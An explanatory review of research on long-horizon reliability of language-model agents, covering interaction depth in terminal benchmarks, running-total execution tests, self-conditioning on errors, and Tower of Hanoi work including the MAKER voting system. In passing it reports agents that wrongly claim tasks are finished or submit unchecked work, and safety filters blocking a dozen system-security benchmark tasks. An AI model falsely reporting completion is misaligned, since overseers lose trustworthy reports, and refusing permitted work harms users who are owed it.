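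The 94% figure is less certain than the difference between turns and depth, because 333 of the 734 tasks have no estimate. This hardly matters for TMax and SETA, where 183 of the 200 sampled tasks are known to be shallow, with a depth of three or less. For FACET and RST, only 95 of the 410 tasks are known to be shallow, and most of the rest went unsolved. Across all four generated datasets, the share known to be shallow is 46%. The unsolved tasks could be deep, shallow but hard, or broken in a way the checks missed.

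The sampling also favoured tasks that some model had already passed, where such results existed. TMax's hardest level makes up about a quarter of that dataset but only 9% of the sample. Huang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged only 6 to 13 turns, depending on the dataset, even with its failed runs included. This is weak evidence, because an agent that wrongly reports a task as finished also stops early.

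### Depth and the failures of other models

If depth makes tasks harder, other models should fail more often on deeper ones. Huang and colleagues tested this against those models' public pass rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TerminalWorld, controlling for work. The rank correlation between depth and pass rate was −0.31 over the 105 solved tasks and −0.49 on Terminal-Bench alone. Once depth was taken into account, the number of turns DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used without a cap had no clear correlation with pass rate (+0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to +0.26).

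The correlation of −0.31 is modest and accounts for about a tenth of the variation in rank, so other factors explain most of the differences in difficulty between these tasks. It is still stronger than the correlations between pass rates and the difficulty labels that generation programs attach to their tasks, which were between −0.07 and −0.11. The difficulty ratings from Terminal-Bench's task writers had a much stronger correlation with pass rates, −0.46, and also agreed with depth. Of the 11 sampled tasks they rated hard, nine needed at least two turns, compared with eight of the other 28.

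Unreliable agents could produce such a correlation. An agent that succeeds in half its attempts at a large enough cap will still fail both attempts a quarter of the time, which moves the recorded depth up a level. Tasks that one agent passes only sometimes are probably hard for others too, so these errors alone would make "deep" tasks look difficult. To test this, Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had passed in both of its uncapped runs. If bad luck were behind the correlation, it should have shrunk, but it strengthened to −0.43. An agent with even odds passes twice in a row a quarter of the time, so some unreliable cases must remain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result.

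Unfamiliar software is harder to rule out as a common cause of depth and failure. An agent unfamiliar with an old release has to run it and read the output, which raises the measured depth. Another model with the same gap in its knowledge may get the task wrong. Depth would then predict failure even if the extra rounds didn't cause it.

When Huang and colleagues divided the tasks into four groups by work and depth, only those high in both were clearly harder. On a scale where 0 is the hardest task in a dataset and 1 the easiest, that group averaged 0.29, and the other three averaged between 0.53 and 0.59. So a long script that an agent can plan in advance was no harder than a short one, and neither was a short task that required checking the machine's output several times. But the dividing line for depth was only two turns, so the result concerns tasks where an agent must read at least one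 output before it can finish. It gives little evidence about whether 40 rounds are harder than 20.

### Tasks built around steps that go wrong

To get tasks high in both, Huang and colleagues had a language-model agent write each task while working inside real software. They chose 136 environments, mostly from TerminalWorld, preferring uncommon software with several interacting parts. The agent explores the environment, picks a goal a user might have and divides it into segments, usually six. For each segment, it writes the instruction, carries it out, and then writes the reference solution and the checks based on what the software did. The next segment starts from the state the previous one left.

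Every segment has at least one key step, where the usual approach fails, with or without an error message, and only running the commands reveals the failure. The agent writes each segment's checks to fail both on the segment's starting state and on the state that the solution produces without its key step. The next segment must use something that exists only after the key step is done. The last segment usually changes the whole system, for example by moving it to another directory, and all the earlier results must still hold afterward.

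In one task, the agent works on a plugin that adds a type of private network connection to Linux. In the fourth segment, it must pack the built files into an archive that works on another machine. An ordinary archive unpacks there without error but doesn't work, because the files contain absolute paths to the directory where they were built. In the fifth segment, the agent turns the corrected archive into an installable package. In the sixth, it moves the installation to a new location, where one service file still points to the old one. The reference solution is 162 lines long, and the recorded depth is 40.

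The agent produced 105 accepted tasks at about $1.08 each. Huang and colleagues then replayed the reference solutions with single key steps removed. The checks for the segment containing the removed step failed in 598 of 604 cases, and those for the next segment failed in 421 of 500. The next segment usually depended on the removed step, but about one key step in six could be skipped without making that segment fail. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes another generator that tries to make added work depend on earlier results, but Huang and colleagues object that such methods don't measure whether an agent has to read those results.

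DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 54 of the 105 new tasks, and 44 of the 54 had a recorded depth of 40 or more. The key steps can't account for all of that depth. Six segments with one key step each might need a dozen turns, two for each segment, one to try the usual way and one to respond to the result. The rest must come from exploration, slow commands and unplanned problems, or from the way the model works.

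### Six models on the new tasks

Each of six models attempted every task twice without a cap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 40%, MiMo-V2.6-Flash 30%, GPT-6 Luna 20% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. The top scores are close and cover slightly different tasks, because safety filters blocked 12 tasks for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and seven for GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly to do with system security, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave no valid result on three more. Of the 90 tasks with results from all six models, 29 were not solved by any model.

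The gaps between models were smaller within a single segment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed about 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash about 74%. Over six segments, this compounds into a nearly threefold difference.

Many failures involved habits that would cause trouble on much shorter tasks. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash submitted their work within three turns, without checking it, in 18% and 20% of their runs, respectively. In another 13% of its runs, GLM-5.3-Flash broke its own terminal session, usually with a setting that closes the shell at the next failed command. In one case, GPT-6 Luna had to run five operations in order and log the results. It sent all five at once, as if the task had no depth. The first operation paused for confirmation and took the commands after it as the answer, so the log came out in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna finished the segment without reading the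 log.

The scores also don't separate the effect of depth from that of the amount of work, because the new tasks have more of both. Huang and colleagues could compare a new task with the original from the same environment in 35 cases. The original had a depth of one in 26 of these pairs, and the new task always had a depth of at least 20. But the median solution also grew from 10 lines to 324. Huang and colleagues didn't build long, shallow tasks in the same software, which would have been a useful comparison.

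An agent needs at least one turn for each segment of instructions, so a task given in six segments has a depth of at least six. To test whether the measured depth came from this splitting, Huang and colleagues merged the segments of each of 25 solved tasks into a single instruction and measured depth again with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They report that depth did not decrease for 17 of the 25 tasks (68%).

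That figure is generous because it includes nine merged tasks that the model failed at their original cap, which Huang and colleagues counted as no decrease. Of the 16 merged tasks the model passed, eight kept their depth, seven fell by one level and one fell by two. At this end of the scale, one level is a factor of two, such as from 40 turns to 20. The merged tasks were still far deeper than those in the older datasets, so giving the model the job in parts does not explain most of the depth. But seeing the whole job in advance seems to have saved many turns in about half of the tasks that can be compared.

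Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,941 samples from 1,272 runs on the new tasks. Its score rose from 2.6% to 4.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 3.4% to 9.1% on an easier benchmark, OpenThoughts-TBLite. Both benchmarks give the whole task in one instruction, so the improvement was not limited to tasks given in segments.

It is unclear whether depth was responsible, because no comparison model was trained on the same number of runs from shallow tasks. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,100 successful runs that averaged only 7.3 turns, and it reached 10.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The training sets and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but large gains evidently do not require deep tasks. In a more careful test, Yang and colleagues trained models on either the shortest or the longest successful runs of the same tasks, and the longest runs gave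 slightly worse results. Training worked better with runs in which the agent had looked at the relevant files before changing them.

### When the agent can guess the output

*D*∗ is a property of the task and the harness, because it is defined for the best possible strategy and the least convenient starting state. The measured depth comes from particular models and a single starting state, so it can be lower or higher than *D*∗. An agent that correctly guesses that a database uses its default port saves a turn that *D*∗ would count, while an agent that merges commands badly uses turns that *D*∗ would leave out.

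Agents under a tight turn cap do seem to reason more instead of checking output. On tasks with a depth of one, Huang and colleagues found that the successful one-turn run contained about twice as many tokens as the run without a cap, although the number of command lines generally stayed about the same. The same tasks will therefore be shallower for a model that knows more or reasons better about what a program will probably print. This may be especially true of the new tasks, since much of their depth comes from the quirks of particular software versions, which a later model could already know.

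Training can also change how an agent copes with a cap on turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. The trained models did much better when they had plenty of turns, but their advantage shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks. The study also compared the next actions that trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B chose in identical situations. On a programming benchmark, the trained version chose better in only 47% of ordinary situations, but in 67% of those that followed a deliberately introduced error. It had learned to recover from mistakes, which uses extra turns. A turn cap could therefore make a task look deeper than it is when the agent relies on this kind of recovery.

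Other training should have the opposite effect. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) instructs agents with a limited number of steps to combine their calls, and to split them only when a later call needs an earlier one's output. This instruction closely follows the definition of interaction depth.

The harness also adds to a task's depth, because it returns at most 10,000 bytes of output per turn and waits at most 60 seconds for a command. A program that takes ten minutes to compile can use up ten turns in which the agent decides nothing. Of the 105 solved tasks written or reviewed by people, 11 had a depth of five or more, partly because the agent had to wait for slow commands and read long outputs. Some of these tasks would be shallower if the harness waited longer.

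Two models were used to limit the influence of any one agent, and this helped on the older datasets. GLM-5.3-Flash lowered the estimate for 40 of the 160 tasks it ran on, and it brought 11 of the 40 deepest tasks below five turns. On the new tasks it lowered only four of 54 estimates. That is weak evidence that the other estimates are accurate, because GLM-5.3-Flash was the weakest of the six models on these tasks and seldom passed them even without a cap. The estimates for the new tasks therefore rest almost entirely on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose successful runs in the six-model comparison averaged 53 turns. GPT-6.1 Sol's successful runs averaged 34 turns without any pressure to use fewer, so measuring again with that model would probably move some of the 17 tasks recorded at 80 turns down to 40.

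## Running totals over thousands of steps

The number of turns an agent needs in a terminal depends partly on what it already knows about the software. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed that influence by giving language models all the facts a task required and telling them exactly which steps to take. The models only had to carry out the steps, which Sinha and colleagues call execution. They suspected that poor execution explained why models failed on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

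The model first receives a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model is given one or more of the words. It looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total that starts at zero, and replies with the new total. If the first turn contains "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right reply is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the right reply is −39.

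The task's length is the number of turns multiplied by the number of words per turn, and Sinha and colleagues varied the two separately. A thousand steps can be a thousand turns of one word each, where the model writes down the total after every step, or a single turn of a thousand words, where it has to reach the answer within one reply.

### Model size and written reasoning

The first tests used one word per turn and open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models generally completed more turns before making a mistake, although the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks.

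If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this to one half gives

*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*),

which is 69 steps if *p* is 99% and 693 if *p* is 99.9%. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is about 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improvements that look tiny on a test of single steps can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes, which is the main argument of the paper. But the formula ignores dependencies between steps, so a longer horizon of this kind does not show that a model has become better at following chains.

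Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, their accuracy declined slowly over the run. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. Some of the decline therefore comes from state tracking, which means keeping a record correct through a sequence of changes, even when each change is easy.

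Written reasoning mattered most when many words came in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, no model got beyond six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 words, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5 added the numbers one at a time, it made about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps.

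These limits are rough, because each frontier model had only 20 to 50 attempts at a given length. With 20 attempts, 16 correct answers are consistent with a true success rate from about 58% to 92%. This uncertainty is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap between GPT-5 and the next model.

The effect of splitting a fixed number of steps into more, shorter turns varied by model. Qwen3-32B did worse when the steps were spread over many turns. Gemma3-12B did well with very few or very many turns and badly in between.

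### Errors that lead to more errors

In the tests with one word per turn, accuracy fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward in the total cannot explain the fall.

The remaining explanations were that the growing history makes the task harder whatever it contains, or that the model reacts to its own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy drops with a fully correct history, the cause is the length of the history. Any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors, since the length stays the same.

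Both effects appeared. Small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even with a correct history. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect with a correct history, but they too got worse as the planted errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them.

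Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The experimenters also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of those turns.

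Asking Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not stop them from self-conditioning. Instructions to recheck the total gave mixed results, partly because the rechecking filled up the context. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better. This is possible because the dependency distance is only one turn, so a model that has the latest correct total does not need the earlier turns.

To see whether real agents behave this way, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld to be similar to self-conditioning. In many of these, the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful action. An agent might do that for other reasons, so this is much weaker evidence than the results with planted errors.

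### Evidence from other models and tasks

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on the frontier models of 2026. The closest follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), used Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The model processed 400 records in a row and numbered each one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of its past counts by ten. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and a reminder of the true count before each later message corrected it within two steps.

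In those runs, an error persisted, which is different from self-conditioning. A model that goes from 110 to 111 when the true count is 101 has still added one correctly, and Sinha and colleagues would score the turn as right. The counter also failed in all 20 runs when Serval put irrelevant text before every record, so a history can cause failures even if it contains no errors.

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on tasks that included keeping several account balances. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Shortening the visible history made success fall faster as tasks got longer, the opposite of what happened with the running total. A single total summarises everything before it, whereas an agent with several balances can lose one it has not used recently. Success fell about as fast when all the operations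 came in one turn, which suggests that the number of steps mattered more than the number of turns.

Some evidence suggests that newer models remain vulnerable. *Pigeonholing* (2026) exposed models to wrong answers before they attempted a problem. After two such answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on spatial reasoning problems had a correlation of only 0.52 with its normal accuracy on the same problems. The errors evidently changed which problems it got right, though the correlation does not show how far its overall accuracy fell. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code that simulates three-dimensional scenes. GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were about a fifth of its scores on short tasks, but they declined much less when it worked in the Codex harness. We can't tell from either result how many running totals a current model could keep.

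### Adding 1,024 numbers in ten rounds

Because addition is associative, a running total does not have to be computed one number at a time. Adding in pairs gives the sum of 1,024 numbers in ten rounds. The lookups do not depend on one another, so they can all be done in one round. GPT-5's 2,176 words therefore involved thousands of operations but required at most 13 sequential rounds, one of lookups and twelve of addition.

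The multi-turn version also requires every intermediate total, and a method called a parallel prefix sum can find these quickly too. The first round adds each number's left-hand neighbour to it. The second adds the result two places to the left of each result, and the distance doubles each round after that. For the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2, the first round gives 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second gives 3, 4, 8 and 10, which are the running totals. For 1,024 numbers, this takes ten rounds and 9,217 additions, compared with 1,023 additions one at a time. Another arrangement takes about twice as many rounds but only about 2,000 additions.

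Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn task can be done in parallel. In theory, a language model could learn to do it in one pass through its layers, without written reasoning. They argue that this does not apply to the multi-turn task, where the model sees each word only after answering the previous turn.

That is true of the timing, but the next word does not depend on what the model answered. At turn 500, a model can ignore its previous total and add up all 500 words again, as long as they are still in its context. The reasoning models may have done something like this, since Sinha and colleagues observed that the models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The test therefore imposes a long chain on a task that needs only a short one. It measures how reliably a model follows the chain it is given, which is useful to know about an agent that works through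 a list line by line.

For a more sequential test, Sinha and colleagues replaced the numbers with 2×2 matrices (grids of four numbers) and asked for their product. They chose this task because a model with a fixed number of layers probably cannot multiply arbitrarily many matrices in one pass. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two. But multiplying two matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, so failing at two is little evidence about long chains. Matrix multiplication is also associative, as is combining shuffles of a set of objects, so a team could multiply 1,024 matrices in ten rounds of pairwise products.

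Computing a cryptographic function is closer to a truly serial task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, which turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. Because 64 of the calls only look up constants and could all be made at the start, the longest chain is 131 calls. No known pairing trick would reduce that chain to a handful of rounds.

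With one provider, the model gave the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer, and 71 other runs produced none. The model succeeded far less often when its earlier reasoning was removed from its context, whereas the reasoning models in the running-total test did well without theirs. Mistakes are also easier to repair in a running total. If the total is seven too high, the agent can subtract seven at any later point, but a wrong number in MD5 scrambles everything after it, so the agent has to go back to the error.

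*SGG-ReflAct* (2026) measured how much of the order of actions is fixed in each of the 24 task types in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. For each type, it took a correct sequence of actions and found the longest chain that could not be reordered. The median length of these chains was four actions, and the maximum was eight.

### Training with fewer, larger steps

The number of steps affects training as well as testing. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) used Sudoku, the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation to build tasks with the same rules and kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Making the tasks longer was enough by itself to make reinforcement learning unstable.

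One reason is that a model has to succeed sometimes to learn from success. If it fills each Sudoku cell correctly 80% of the time, it completes a puzzle with 20 empty cells about once in 87 attempts, and one with 45 empty cells about once in 23,000. The other reason is that a single reward at the end does not identify which action caused a failure, so training can discourage dozens of correct entries because of one wrong one.

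Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One let the model bundle several actions into a larger one, such as filling three cells at once. The other divided the goal into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, and rewarded the model for each. Both made training more stable and improved the results. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, bundles whose size the model chose worked better than bundles of a fixed size.

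Bundling removes turns, most of which were unnecessary, but the agent does the same work. To solve a Sudoku with 45 empty cells, it still has to deduce all 45 numbers. The whole grid is visible from the start, so the interaction depth is one, and filling one cell per turn follows an imposed chain much like the running total. In web navigation, by contrast, a page may have to load before the agent can know what to click next.

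Models trained this way often handled longer tasks than they had practised on. In one example from WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve puzzles with 45. The ability did not extend to puzzles that needed a new technique, so the model had become more reliable at steps it already knew.

Other training does not always carry over to longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned from worked examples to complete four-step tasks perfectly, but it solved only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. Even when the experimenters supplied correct earlier steps, the model chose the right action only 68.8% of the time in steps five through eight of the eight-step tasks. At that rate, it would get all four steps right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. The later steps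 were therefore harder even without earlier mistakes, perhaps because the model had more accumulated material to read.

*h1*, another training study, joins simple problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier answers. It rewards only the final answer and makes the chains longer as training proceeds. This let reinforcement learning continue much further before the gains levelled off.

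## The Tower of Hanoi, from early failures to a million correct moves

The Tower of Hanoi, one of the puzzles that led Sinha and colleagues to study execution, has three pegs and a stack of *n* disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other *n* − 1 must all be on the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move again to end up on top of it. The fewest moves for *n* disks, *T*(*n*), is therefore 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disk needs one move, this gives

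*T*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least seven moves with three disks, 1,023 with ten and 1,048,575 with twenty. In June 2025, leading reasoning models failed at about eight disks. Five months later, a system built on a small model solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake.

### Where the models failed

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks lettered blocks in a given order.

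The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, pairs of people or blocks, without changing the rules. The models made 25 attempts at each size and could not use tools. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, or 127 to 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its attempts at eight disks and almost none at nine. The models failed on the other puzzles after far fewer moves, at four checkers a side in Checker Jumping (24 moves) and three pairs in River Crossing (11 moves). Near collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning.

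### Output limits, impossible puzzles and small errors

The first well-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for at most 12 disks, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. The original River Crossing tests also included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials.

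The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Apple's revised paper drops those cases, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. The objection about output length is much weaker. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit. Cutting an answer short also wouldn't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues point out early in the models' answers, typically around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks.

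In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time from the current position, so that it didn't need to write long answers. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often moving disks back and forth endlessly. But on River Crossing, the model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings are safe. The number of moves is evidently a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles.

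A more ordinary explanation for the collapse is that small errors accumulate. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises the Apple study for neglecting such simple explanations. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve six disks in 53% of attempts, seven in 28%, eight in 8% and nine in 0.6%. The drop looks sudden because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The first mistake would come at move 100 on average, as it did with ten disks. A constant error rate can't explain everything, though, because with 12 disks Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to fail before move 50.

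*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the simpler explanation. Models had to list the first moves for ten disks with shuffled labels, using a method given in the prompt. Their accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

Apple's result still matters, because a model that knows the method but can't carry it out for 255 moves has a serious limitation. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* acknowledges that many people also fail at eight disks, but replies that people invented computers to do such tedious work. Shojaee and colleagues similarly argue that Lawsen's program shows that a model can produce standard code, but not that it can follow the steps itself.

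Their test with supplied algorithms is less convincing. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was the usual recursive method, which requires the model to track a stack of unfinished subproblems as well as the disks.

Newer models still show the pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They interpret abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts, because they expect accuracy to decline gradually under real algorithmic reasoning. But their own formula for accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi is *p* raised to the power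 2^*n* − 1, where *p* is the chance of getting each move right and *n* is the number of disks. Under this formula, accuracy drops abruptly as disks are added for any model with a constant error rate.

### A million calls that each make one move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, assumed the model would make errors and built a system, MAKER, to correct them. MAKER divides the twenty-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 subtasks of one move each and gives each subtask to fresh calls of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning or tools.

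The prompt for each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all twenty disks and a two-part strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The call returns a move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next subtask. The prompt leaves out earlier moves and reasoning, so a call cannot be affected by the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which a history of mistakes misleads the model.

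The supplied strategy probably made a large difference. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also restarted their model from the current position, but with prompts close to Apple's standard ones, which contain no strategy. Without a strategy, a solver has to start from the largest disk that is out of place, work out where the next largest must go to free it, and continue down to a disk that can move. With the supplied two-part rule, it only has to look at the last move and the top of each peg.

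Meyerson and colleagues first measured error rates on random samples of moves. Small models were about as accurate as more expensive reasoning models, and the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. For replies of normal length, the rate was on the order of one in a thousand. That would be excellent on most tests, but it would produce about a thousand errors over the puzzle's million moves.

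### Voting on every move

To remove these errors, MAKER samples the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3. If the first three calls agree, the vote is over. If only the second is wrong, the right answer needs the next two votes to win four to one.

Suppose that each call is right with probability *p* and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after *a* votes against it, it has *a* + *k* votes, and any particular sequence of such votes has probability *p*^(*a* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*a*. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)^(*a* + *k*) × *p*^*a*. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever *a* is. It follows that

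chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If calls are right 90% of the time, for example, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 for a single call and 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1, with a lead of three. If calls are right 99.9% of the time, the figures for the twenty-disk puzzle are as follows.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
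|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

This costs surprisingly little. Since the first three votes nearly always agree, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three calls per move. If *s* is the number of steps, *c* the price of a call and *v* the share of replies that the system keeps, then

expected cost ≈ *c* × *s* × *k* / (*v* × (2*p* − 1)).

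The lead *k* has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of *s*. At 99.9% accuracy per call, a 95% chance of solving forty disks would require a lead of five. Forty disks would take about a million times as many moves as twenty and cost about 1.75 million times as much. The votes on each move can run at the same time, so the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what happens if each call makes *m* moves. Two calls then agree only if all *m* moves match, so the cost contains a factor of 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), which grows exponentially with *m*. At 99.9% accuracy per move, calls of 10,000 moves would cost about 15,000 times as much as calls of one. But calls of 100 moves would cost about a quarter less than calls of one, because there are fewer votes to get wrong and a lead of two votes is enough. The case for single-move calls therefore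 depends on models making more errors per move in long replies, which the formulas leave out.

### Errors that voting does not remove

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so MAKER tries to discard replies that are likely to share a mistake. It rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks the model again. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. In one of them, the model treated moving disk 2 from underneath disk 1 as legal, listed three legal moves where the strategy should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. An earlier version of the system repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, which led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

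MAKER solved the puzzle without an error, but one move took 18 votes. Several calls mistook a peg's bottom disk, number 14, for its top one and put disk 13 on it. These calls did not all give the same resulting position. Since MAKER counts only identical answers together, this split the wrong votes, and the right answer won.

A similar one-move method worked less well on Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026, *LEAD*). Most moves were easy, but with 12 or more checkers a side, o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If a call is right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right answer to 23%, and a lead of ten reduces it to 1.7%. One-move calls with o4-mini failed beyond 11 checkers a side, which takes 143 moves. On single moves of the Tower of Hanoi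 with up to 12 disks, its error rate was never above 8%.

Pushkin and Abbé addressed this by letting the model look ahead. When the votes on a move are split, the model predicts eight moves from the current position and eight from the one before, and the system takes its votes from these longer predictions. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and correct. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 checkers a side. The hard moves also differed between models, so a vote among different models might avoid some errors.

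### Why this chain was manageable

Each of the million moves depends on the ones before it, but very little information passes from one move to the next. An agent needs only the current position of the disks, which fits in a line or two of text however many moves came before. In principle it doesn't even need the previous move, because the shortest solution never visits a position twice. The strategy also removes almost all the planning, since the agent can choose the right move in each call without considering later ones.

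Anyone can also work out a move from its number alone. If the number in binary ends in no zeros, the smallest disk moves; if it ends in one zero, the second smallest moves, and so on. Each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction. When the total number of disks is even, odd-numbered disks go from the first peg to the middle to the third and back to the first, and even-numbered disks go the other way.

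The move that took 18 votes was the 10,242nd. In binary, 10,242 ends in one zero, so disk 2 moves. Disk 2 moves on every fourth move, starting with the second, so it has already moved 2,560 times. It cycles from the first peg to the third, then to the middle, and back to the first. Since 2,560 is one more than a multiple of three, the disk is on the third peg and must now go to the middle one, the answer that won the vote.

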